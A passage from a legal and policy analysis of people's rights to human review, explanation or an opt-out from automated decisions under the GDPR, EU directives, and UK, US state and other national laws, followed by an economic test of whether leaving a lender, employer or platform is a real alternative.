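The main guidance on the other conditions is a set of guidelines, usually cited as WP251, that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. For human involvement to count, someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider the relevant data.

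The bank can have a loan officer read every file that scores above 5% and give the officer the power to approve it. The bank's refusals then fall outside Article 22, although the article may still apply to the bureau. Alternatively, the bank can leave the refusals to software and comply with the article. Regulators look at what the employee does because the cheapest option is to pay someone to confirm the software's refusals without reviewing them, then claim that Article 22 doesn't apply.

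Some lenders automate only approvals and send every other application to a person. This removes most of the reason for complaint, but Article 22 still applies because it is not limited to refusals. The GDPR did not keep the 1995 directive's exception for decisions that grant a person's request, so a lender still needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for its automatic approvals.

### Which effects are serious enough

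A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status. WP251's examples include cancelling a contract, refusing a benefit that the law grants, and denying citizenship. Other decisions count if they affect a person about as seriously, for instance by significantly changing their circumstances or choices, having a long-lasting impact, or excluding them from something important. WP251 mentions decisions about access to credit, health services, employment and education. The GDPR's preamble names the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention, so the decisions about the loan applicant and the job applicant both count.

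A decision can have a "similarly significant" effect under Article 22 even when little money is at stake. Case C-203/22, discussed below, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. Advertising usually does not have such an effect, but WP251 gives the example of someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans, takes one out and goes further into debt.

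Platform work is harder to classify because the software makes many small decisions about each driver. Mike distinguishes between not being selected for one transaction, which is not significant enough, and being flagged, downranked or sanctioned, which affects a person's standing in the system and future opportunities. A driver who is not offered one ride would have no claim, but one whose account the platform deactivates clearly would. The distinction is sensible, though a driver who is repeatedly passed over may not be able to tell whether the platform has downranked them or just not selected them each time.

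### Prohibition or right

Article 22(1) gives a person "the right not to be subject to" a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this forbids such a decision unless an exception applies, or only allows the person to object to it.

The second reading is supported by the article's wording, which describes a right, and by its place in the chapter on people's rights, directly after the right to object. Mike names Tosoni, and Thouvenin and colleagues, as its defenders. But this reading makes the exception for explicit consent hard to explain. If a controller could go ahead until somebody objected, there would be little reason to ask for consent. The preamble also describes the cases in which automated decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. The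 regulators in WP251, and most of the scholars whom Mike discusses, read the article as a prohibition.

The disagreement has large practical consequences. For example, an employer with no exception to rely on might use software that rejects 1,000 applicants. If Article 22(1) is a right that applicants have to invoke, and 20 do, the employer has to deal with 20 cases and the other 980 rejections stand. If it is a prohibition, all 1,000 rejections are unlawful, which also protects applicants who never learn that software rejected them. A regulator can act without waiting for a complaint, and the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

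In SCHUFA the Court of Justice described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. Mike treats the dispute over whether the person must invoke it as resolved, and anyone who has to apply the law should do the same. For exit rights, this means that the person is protected without doing anything, but no general right to object remains once an exception lifts the prohibition. What the person can then demand depends on the exception.

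| Exception | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | No right to have a human decide | Human intervention, a chance to give one's point of view, and a right to contest |
| Law | Whatever that law provides | Whatever that law provides, but it must contain suitable safeguards |
| Explicit consent | Freedom to refuse, so there must be another route | The same rights as under the contract exception |

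### The contract exception gives review, not an opt-out

A lender will usually rely on the exception for decisions that are "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract". WP251 interprets "necessary" narrowly. If the controller could achieve its aim by effective means that intrude less on privacy, the automated decision is not necessary. In WP251's example, an employer might qualify if it receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and cannot in practice find suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications.

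By that standard, a local bank with a lending team and a dozen loan applications a day would struggle to show that automation is necessary. A large online lender that promises an answer within minutes has a better case, because speed is part of what it sells. But the lender chose to sell speed, and if that were enough, any business could make automation necessary by advertising fast decisions. The Court of Justice has not settled how to treat this argument.

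If the bank does meet the test, the contract exception gives the applicant human review but no opt-out. Article 22(3) requires the bank to provide at least human intervention, a chance for the applicant to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. The applicant can contest a refusal only after it happens. If they write "please have a person decide this" on the application form, the bank may agree, but the article doesn't oblige it to. It can let the software refuse the loan and then, if the applicant asks, have a loan officer look at the 7%, the record behind it and anything the applicant adds.

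The GDPR's right to object, in Article 21, doesn't fill the gap. It covers processing that a controller justifies by a public task or by its own legitimate interests, so an applicant can't use it against a bank that processes data because a contract requires it. If a bureau relies on legitimate interests, the applicant can object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the bureau must stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. But if the objection succeeds, the bank may refuse the loan because it has no score.

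After SCHUFA, the bureau needs its own exception, but it has no contract with the applicant. Because the text refers to a contract with "a" data controller, one could argue that the bank's contract is enough. But it is doubtful that a score the bureau calculates for sale to many lenders is necessary for this particular loan.

The other possibility is a national law that authorises scoring. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act dealt with scoring, but the Court of Justice expressed serious doubts about its compatibility with the GDPR and left the question to the Wiesbaden court. Without a valid law or another exception, a bureau breaks the prohibition whenever it produces a score that lenders draw on strongly. Such a bureau has a strong interest in persuading lenders to give its scores less weight.

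### Consent requires somewhere else to go

Explicit consent is the one exception that works as an opt-out. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so people must have a genuine choice and be able to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment. A bank that asks loan applicants to consent to an automated decision must therefore offer an alternative to those who refuse, which in practice means having a loan officer decide. If refusing ends the application, the consent of those who agreed is also invalid, and the bank cannot rely on this exception.

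It is less clear how good the alternative has to be. Some delay should not count as a detriment, because a person needs time to read a file. A €200 fee for the human route, or a higher interest rate for the same risk, would be much harder to defend. An applicant who consents can withdraw consent before the decision, but withdrawing it afterwards does not make the decision unlawful. An applicant who consents and is then refused also has the review rights in Article 22(3).

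A bank that can use the contract exception therefore has little reason to ask for consent, because it would then have to run a second process for people who refuse. The people who most need an alternative are also often those whose consent is least likely to be valid. The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly if the controller is a public authority. A benefit claimant who must click "I agree" to have a claim processed has not given the consent the GDPR requires. Job applicants are in a similar position if they fear that refusing will count against them.

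### Decisions authorised by law

Public agencies will normally rely on the exception for decisions that EU or national law authorises. The authorising law must contain suitable measures to protect the person, but Article 22 does not specify a minimum set of measures for such laws. The preamble recommends human intervention in every case, but a preamble guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself. A benefit claimant must therefore look for an exit right in the statute that authorises the agency's system.

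Short summaries of Article 22 can obscure when human intervention is compulsory. The Irish Data Protection Commission's leaflet *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the three exceptions together and says the safeguards "may include" human intervention. That is accurate for decisions authorised by law, but human intervention is compulsory for those based on a contract or consent. A lender who relied on the leaflet might therefore fail to offer it.

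### Explaining the decision

A loan applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused has little to tell a reviewer. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22.

The phone operator in that case had refused the customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached this result. Austrian authorities and courts agreed that she was entitled to meaningful information, but when she tried to enforce the order, the city of Vienna considered that the agency had already told her enough. The Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice what the agency owed her and whether it could withhold trade secrets.

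The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. It could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

Suppose the bureau's record shows that the loan applicant has debts of €9,000. If the bureau explains that the score would have been 4.8% instead of 7% with debts of €5,000, an applicant who has already repaid a €4,000 loan knows what to tell the reviewer. But the bureau may not know that the bank's threshold is 5%, and the bank may not know how the score responds to debt. A full explanation identifies a change in the data from *x* to *x′* that would have brought the score down to the threshold:

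*s(x′) ≤ t*.

The bureau knows *s* and the bank knows *t*, so the applicant should ask both.

An explanation of this kind shows one way to get a different result and leaves out others, and it can be true even if the model is poor. Mike discusses software methods that approximate how a model behaves near a particular case, as well as Doshi-Velez and Kim's warning that such partial explanations may omit critical logic. Rudin goes further, arguing that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand from the start.

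The Court held that a controller who believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national rule that generally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake is incompatible with the GDPR. A bureau therefore can't refuse an explanation merely by claiming a trade secret, as SCHUFA had tried to do. But the applicant may still not see enough to detect a faulty or biased score, as Mike points out, and a contested request may take far longer to resolve than the loan offer stays open.

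Regulators have fined lenders for poor explanations. Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna Bank in March 2022. According to Mike, Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used, such as contact and financial information, but not the circumstances that would always lead to a refusal. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit records, and the company had not adequately explained the refusals when they asked.

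It is unclear whether people can demand this information when a human was involved in the decision. Metikoš and Ausloos, whose case law review Mike summarises, found that national courts disagree about whether the duty to explain the logic applies to decisions outside Article 22. If it doesn't, a bank that adds a loan officer to the process may avoid the prohibition and also have less to explain.

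### Sensitive data

The last step further restricts decisions that pass the earlier ones. An automated decision may not use special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the use on grounds of substantial public interest. Both cases require safeguards. If the bank's model uses such data, the contract exception alone therefore does not permit the decision.

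Few lenders would include a field for religion, but other data can reveal it indirectly. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a case about officials' declarations of interests, that the name of someone's partner can count as sensitive data because it may reveal sexual orientation. A bank that analyses the loan applicant's current account may see payments to a clinic, a church and a trade union. If the model uses these payments, the bank needs explicit consent or a law that allows this, so removing them before calculating the score is usually easier.

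### The claimant, the job applicant and the driver

The benefit claimant can easily satisfy the early steps of the Article 22 test, because refusing a statutory benefit has legal effects. It is harder to determine whether an exception permits the decision. Consent is rarely valid and there is normally no contract, so the answer depends on the law that authorises the system and the safeguards in that law.

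In the job applicant's case, the employer will argue that software is necessary to deal with the number of applications. If that argument succeeds, the applicant gets a review after being rejected. The GDPR gives the employer, as controller, a month to respond to a request for review, and longer if the request is complex. The employer may have filled the post by then.

The driver already has a contract, and the platform will argue that automated fraud detection is necessary to perform it. This argument is more convincing for suspending an account during an investigation than for closing it permanently, since the platform can have a person check the evidence first. If the exception does cover permanent closure, the driver can still demand human review.

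### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a rule allowing such decisions only under one of the three existing exceptions. It also extended the contract exception, so that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

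EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, while human intervention became a formality. The first concern is the stronger one. The current contract exception applies only where automation is necessary, which forces a lender to consider whether people could make the decisions. If that no longer mattered, almost any lender could automate, and even fewer would have a reason to rely on consent and provide an alternative. The risk that human review becomes a formality already exists under the current text, and the proposal did not remove the right to obtain that review.

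Replacing the "right" with a list of permitted cases has limited legal effect, because both versions forbid automated decisions outside the exceptions and the Court of Justice already interprets the current one as a prohibition. However, people may find it harder to recognise and use a protection that the law no longer describes as their right.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, first dropped the change and then brought part of it back. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, EDRi welcomed the fact that the Council's compromise text of 20 February appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. In an explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council reinstated a milder version of the amendment. This version kept the right, the prohibition and the wording of the exceptions, and moved the Commission's point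 about necessity into the preamble.

The next compromise, of 21 May, followed the same approach. According to the preamble in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a controller may use a solely automated decision even if a human could also make it, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. This test compares automated methods only with each other, whereas WP251 also leaves room to ask whether a human could make the decision. A preamble carries less weight than an article, but courts use it to interpret ambiguous words, and "necessary" is ambiguous. For the loan applicant, the May text would preserve review after a refusal but weaken the argument that the bank should have had a person decide from the start.

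After the May wording, the Council produced a fourth compromise in June, and member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to adopt an earlier version (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only when Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Parliament's members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments.

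Until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, Article 22 applies in its original form. A lender using the contract exception should therefore keep a record of why a human decision would not have met the need, even if it expects the law to stop requiring that record.

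## Finding the right that applies under other laws

Article 22 forbids some automated decisions, lets people avoid others by refusing consent, and gives them human review of many that go ahead. Most other provisions do only one of these things, and some only require the organisation to tell people about its system. Rules within one jurisdiction may also differ for loans, jobs and benefits, so it helps to sort them by what they do instead of by country.

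The designs differ in what happens to someone who does nothing. Under a prohibition, a human has to decide even if the person affected has never heard of the law. An opt-out leaves the decision to the system unless the person objects in time. With a right to human review, the system's refusal stands unless the person asks for a review. If the law only requires notice, the refusal stands whatever the person does, unless another law provides a remedy.

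### Prohibitions

The strictest rule, Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), protects the ride-hailing driver. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through a platform, or make any other decision that harms them as much. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees. It applies however small a part software played in the decision, and it has no exceptions for contracts or consent. A human must therefore decide even on a temporary suspension, although Article 22 of the GDPR might let software do so.

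The directive also tries to keep that person's role from becoming a formality. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and must train those staff, let them override the software, and not punish them for doing so. Under Article 11, the driver gets a contact person, and written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, compensate her. However, Article 11 does not cover "business users" as defined in a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries, so it may exclude some self-employed people.

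Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds states, not companies, so a driver whose government missed this deadline cannot enforce it directly against a private platform, but she can still rely on Article 22.

California has a weaker prohibition that protects only employees. From 1 July 2027, Senate Bill 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on the system, a human must corroborate the output, and the employer may not use output that the human cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law applies to public and private employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports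 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, over the California Chamber of Commerce's objections about compliance costs and penalties. He had vetoed an earlier version a year before because he considered it overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

The corroboration may be weak because the bill's text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lets the human use the same data that produced the output. Checking that data can expose a faulty calculation but not faulty data. For example, if a warehouse scanner missed half of an employee's work, the low productivity score will still match the scanner log.

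A dismissed employee receives a notice with the details of a human contact and can request a description of the data used. But the law gives the employee no right to be heard before the dismissal or to have it reconsidered. Earlier versions would also have covered "workers" and the deactivation of accounts, given people a copy of 12 months of their data, and let them sue. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the final law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and either can also ask a court for punitive damages. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and contains its own protection from algorithmic management.

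SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, so it doesn't help the job applicant. It probably doesn't help the driver either, because Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, made most app-based drivers in California independent contractors. Proposition 22 does require companies to offer an appeals process to drivers whose contracts they terminate.

### Opt-outs

California's privacy regulations, written by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), start from a general right to opt out, but their exceptions remove much of it. The rules on automated decisions bind businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules do not cover government bodies, so they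 give benefit claimants no rights.

Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the opt-out applies only to "significant decisions" made without human involvement. These decisions provide or deny credit, housing, education, health care, employment or independent contract work. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. In its replies to comments on the draft, the CPPA defended this limit by saying that decisions without human involvement are riskier.

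The business must give notice no later than when it collects the data for the system. The notice must name the specific decision, explain how the system contributes to it, and describe how the business will decide about people who opt out. If an employee takes part without meeting the test for human involvement, the notice must also explain what that employee does. Someone who misses the notice can opt out later, and the business then has 15 business days to stop processing their data with the system. Opting out later does not by itself reverse a decision the system has already made.

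A business does not have to offer the opt-out in three situations:

- It lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.
- It uses the system for hiring or admissions, solely to assess how well someone would perform at work or in an educational programme. The system must work for that purpose and not discriminate unlawfully.
- It uses the system solely to allocate work or set pay, under the same two conditions.

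The appeal exception lets the business choose which exit people get. A platform that does not want drivers to opt out of fraud detection can offer them appeals instead. Many other businesses will probably do the same, because appeals usually cost them less than opt-outs. The reviewer must consider whatever the person submits and meet much the same standard of competence and authority as a human involved in the original decision. The business normally has 45 days to respond and can extend this to 90, a long time for a driver without an income.

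The hiring exception is worse for the person, because it removes the opt-out without requiring an appeal. A job applicant who fails an automated aptitude test may be entitled only to the notice and an explanation of how the test produced the result. But the exception covers only the ability to do the job. Under the regulations, someone's interest in finding work elsewhere is not "performance at work", so an employer that uses software to predict which applicants will soon leave would struggle to rely on the exception.

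A loan applicant dealing with a bank will usually have to rely on federal credit law. The regulations list lending as a significant decision, but the statute behind them exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That includes most of the data a bank collects from someone who applies for a personal loan. Federal credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal and lets people dispute errors in their credit reports, but neither right gets the applicant a new decision from a human.

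China's rule is shorter and has no list of exceptions. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies when an automated decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests. The person can demand an explanation from the organisation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The article doesn't specify what kind of decision must replace the automated one or set a deadline for it.

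South Korean law is more specific about what happens after a refusal. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or have a human reconsider it, unless it has a justified reason not to. The right to refuse doesn't apply if the decision rests on consent, a contract or a law, in which case people have mainly a right to an explanation. The right to refuse also doesn't cover automatic decisions that administrative agencies make under the country's general law on public administration. Consent has almost the opposite effect to the one it has under the GDPR, because a loan applicant in Seoul who agrees to automated processing loses the right to refuse the decision.

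The EU has a pure opt-out from profiling in recommender systems, where the stakes are lower than for a loan or a job. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Users don't need a reason to choose it, and platforms have no exception. This version is cheap to provide because software still ranks the posts or products, so platforms don't have to hire people to do it.

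### Human review after the decision

The United Kingdom has moved from prohibiting certain automated decisions to providing for their review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. They apply to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are made without "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling.

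An organisation in the UK may now make most such decisions on any ordinary legal ground, including its own legitimate interests, without showing that automation is necessary for a contract. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, are still prohibited unless the person explicitly consents, or the decision has a basis in a contract or law and serves a substantial public interest. Organisations cannot base automated decisions on the Act's new list of "recognised" legitimate interests. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, so the scope of these rights could change without another Act of Parliament.

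If a lender relies on its legitimate interests, British applicants can use the general right to object before it decides. This right has the same limits as in the EU, so it is weaker than an opt-out.

The benefit claimant loses less from the change than the others do. Article 22C applies to British public bodies as well as companies, so the claimant's right to a human no longer depends on the statute behind the agency's system.

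Even official guidance can be out of date on this point. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, a page from the UK's data protection regulator, has a banner announcing that the Act's data protection provisions are in force, but the text below it still describes the old Article 22 and its three exceptions. A rejected applicant who relied on that text might accuse a lender of breaking a prohibition that no longer exists, when the useful step is to ask for human intervention.

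The EU now gives borrowers a broader right than either version of Article 22. The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. If a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, the applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses a loan after such an assessment must tell the applicant about these rights. In the earlier example, the loan officer must therefore be prepared to reconsider the 7% chance of default as well as the data behind it. Because the directive places this duty on the lender, the officer may still need the credit bureau's help.

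Article 20 of the Digital Services Act sets a comparable rule for online platforms. When a platform removes someone's content or suspends their account for illegal content or a breach of its terms of service, the user has at least six months to complain. The platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Small companies are exempt. A seller on a large marketplace could use this rule, but the ride-hailing driver probably couldn't, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service.

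The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives people rights when an automated system "materially influences" an unfavourable decision about education, a job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's earlier AI Act, which had never taken effect. The threshold is low, since the output must affect the result and be more than a trivial factor but need not decide the case. The organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days of the decision. The person can then ask to correct the data and have a human reconsider the decision, although the law qualifies this right to review.

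Reviewers need training and the authority to change the decision. They must consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to that output. But the organisation must provide review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. A lender could argue that reviewing thousands of small refusals would cost more than the loans are worth. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, describes the right to request review without this qualification. The right to correct data doesn't extend to predictions or scores, so the loan applicant could correct a debt recorded as €9,000 that should be €5,000 but could not demand a correction to the 7% itself.

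The law also covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes fraud prevention. Each limit probably excludes a driver whom fraud software deactivates. The law lists benefit decisions, but its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether that includes a state agency. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must usually give organisations 60 days to correct a violation before acting. The act's first-year budget assumes enforcement will need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

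The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The attorney general must issue rules on the notices and the review by the same date, and an article in the National Law Review warned that the final rules might arrive close to it. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). In late November, Zweifel-Keegan was still advising organisations to prepare for 1 January.

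Brazil's right to review does not guarantee a human reviewer. Article 20 of its general data protection law lets people request a review of any solely automated decision that affects their interests, whereas most other laws require a "significant" effect. The 2018 text required a natural person to do the review. The government deleted those words before the law took effect, and when Congress tried to restore a human reviewer in 2019, the president vetoed the change. An organisation can therefore review a decision by running the case through software again. That could correct a refusal if someone has updated the data, but it is of little use if the error lies in the model itself.

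Kenyan law better protects people who don't know that an automated system has made a decision about them. Section 35 of the Data Protection Act 2019 starts with a prohibition and exceptions like those in the GDPR. When an organisation makes a significant decision solely by automated means, it must notify the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The person can then ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. A job applicant who would otherwise have received an ordinary rejection email therefore learns that the decision was automated and can contest it.

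### Notice and explanation only

Some laws give people a right to an explanation but not to human review. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets someone obtain an explanation from an organisation that used the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment, managing workers and deciding on public benefits. Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision, so it can cover decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It doesn't apply if another EU law already gives a right to the same explanation.

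It is uncertain when Article 86 of the EU AI Act starts to apply. A 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for the high-risk systems that the article covers until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so one could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part of the Act. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a claimant should ask for an explanation under Article 86 without relying on it alone.

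Australia's rule is even more modest. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially contribute to, and what kinds of personal data those programs use. The rule covers federal agencies but exempts most small businesses. It does not give people a right to learn whether a program decided their case, to object, or to get a review. It is mainly useful to journalists, regulators and advocacy groups who want to find out where automated decisions are made.

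### When a human takes part

An organisation can often avoid these rights by involving a person, but not under every law. Suppose the bank's loan officer reads each file, understands the score and sometimes overrules it. Article 22, the UK safeguards and the California opt-out then no longer apply to the bank. The SCHUFA ruling may still bring the credit bureau under Article 22, but British courts don't have to follow it because it came after Brexit. The applicant keeps the right to review under the Consumer Credit Directive, because the assessment involved automated processing. An applicant in Colorado would also keep the right to review if the score affected the result.

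Laws that apply only to solely automated decisions give organisations a reason to involve a person, which is useful if that person considers the case properly. But applicants lose the right to review when the organisation says a person was involved, and they usually can't check whether that is true. Laws that also cover partly automated decisions avoid this problem but require more reviews, including of cases that a person has already considered carefully. A company that operates under several of these laws may find it easier to offer everyone a review than to prove how much attention a person gave each case.

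### What the four people can demand

The table assumes that software alone made each decision, that the organisation is large enough for the law to apply, and that EU member states have put the two directives into national law. The California column describes the rules that apply from January 2027.

| Person | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loan applicant** | An explanation and human review of the assessment and the refusal, for most consumer loans up to €100,000 | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the refusal | Against a bank, usually only reasons for the refusal and correction of credit-report errors, under federal law |
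| **Benefit claimant** | The safeguards in the law that authorises the system; possibly an explanation under the AI Act | The same rights as the loan applicant, against the agency | Nothing under the privacy rules; the claimant has to use the benefit scheme's own appeal |
| **Job applicant** | Human review after rejection if the employer relies on the contract exception; a human from the start if it relies on consent and the applicant refuses | The same rights as the loan applicant, against the employer | Advance notice and an explanation on request; an opt-out or a human appeal, unless the hiring exception applies |
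| **Ride-hailing driver** | A human decision before the platform suspends or closes the account; usually also written reasons and a reply to a review request within two weeks | The same rights as the loan applicant, against the platform | Advance notice, an explanation on request, and either an opt-out or a human appeal, as the platform chooses |

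## Testing whether people can leave a lender, employer or platform

Where the law gives a refused person nothing more than reasons, as it does most people who apply to a Californian bank for a loan, going elsewhere is the only exit left. A lender that doesn't want to offer reviews can also argue that its competitors are exit enough. That argument needs checking, because someone may have many places to apply and still little chance of getting what the first one refused them. (A benefit claimant has no other provider at all, so for welfare the argument fails at once.)

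### The leaving test

Leaving is a real option only if the expected value of the best alternative, minus the cost of moving, exceeds the value of staying:

*p × B − C > V*.

Here *p* is the chance that the alternative accepts the person, *B* is what acceptance would be worth to them, *C* is the cost of moving, and *V* is the value of staying, including any chance that a review succeeds.

Suppose a bank wrongly refuses someone a car loan that would have been worth €1,000 to them. Applying to another lender takes €100 worth of time and trouble. Asking the bank for a review costs €50 and has a 30% chance of success, so staying is worth €250. Leaving is worth more than staying only if the second lender is more than 35% likely to approve the loan. At 80%, leaving is worth €700.

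Leaving can pass the test and still be an inadequate remedy. If the bank offered no review, staying would be worth nothing, and leaving would pass with *p* just above 10%. A bank could therefore pass by treating the people who stay as badly as possible. Anyone judging the remedy should also compare the left side of the inequality with what the person lost. The applicant in the example lost €1,000, so even with an 80% chance of approval from a second lender, they would still be €300 short on average.

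### What it costs to move

The first difficulty in leaving is finding an alternative. If each lender independently has a chance *p* of approving the loan, an applicant needs 1/*p* applications on average to get an approval, which is 1.25 when *p* is 80% and five when it is 20%. Each job application may take more effort than a loan application, since each employer can set its own form and tests.

People who leave also lose their history. A borrower's bank can see years of salary payments, while a new lender may see only a credit report. A driver who moves to a rival platform without her ratings may get worse trips until she earns new ratings.

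Contracts can also penalize leaving. EU law caps the fee for repaying a consumer loan early at 1% of the amount repaid, so the fee for moving an €8,000 loan is at most €80. Losing a bonus can be a bigger obstacle than a fee. If a platform pays a driver $150 for completing 60 trips in a week, she loses the $150 if she does 20 of those trips for a competitor. *Exclusionary effects of incentive schemes* (Ennis, 2025), an early draft based on a model and a large driver survey, identifies conditions under which bonuses that resemble loyalty discounts probably make drivers less likely to work for several platforms.

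Lost income during the move matters most to people with no other earnings. *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (2022) describes a survey of 576 Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States in 2020 and 2021, about 40% of whom relied entirely on this work. A driver who already has a second account can switch the same day. Sharp (2026) told a US House committee that most app-based earners report using several platforms during a work period, citing data from the witness's own organisation. But in a poll reported by Insurance Journal (2018), only 20% of drivers said they drove equally for Uber and Lyft. The two figures are eight years apart and measure different things. The test requires knowing how much of a driver's income the second platform could replace, and neither figure measures that.

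Finally, an unsuccessful application can hurt later ones. Credit reports in the United States and Britain don't record refusals, but they record lenders' formal checks, and several of these in a short time can lower a score. In hiring, a vendor may reuse an applicant's earlier results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vendor pymetrics, which screened applicants with online games, stored each person's results and used them again if the person applied through pymetrics to another position within 330 days. Applicants didn't have to replay the games, but they also couldn't try for a better result.

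These costs can keep people on a platform that treats them worse than a rival would. Suppose a driver earns $700 a week because the software sends her poor trips. To move, she would have to wait two weeks for approval without income, earn $600 a week for ten weeks while she built up ratings, and then earn $800 a week. Over half a year she would make $18,200 by staying and $17,200 by leaving. If she could keep driving for the first platform until the second approved her, she would make $18,800 in the half-year after she moved, so leaving would be the better choice. But a driver whose account the platform has already closed can't keep earning there while she waits. She will take the rival's offer because she has nothing to stay for, so her move is weak evidence of how much she lost.

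### Five lenders and one score

The hardest term to estimate is *p*, the chance that a second organisation will accept someone whom the first has refused, because the second may make the same mistake.

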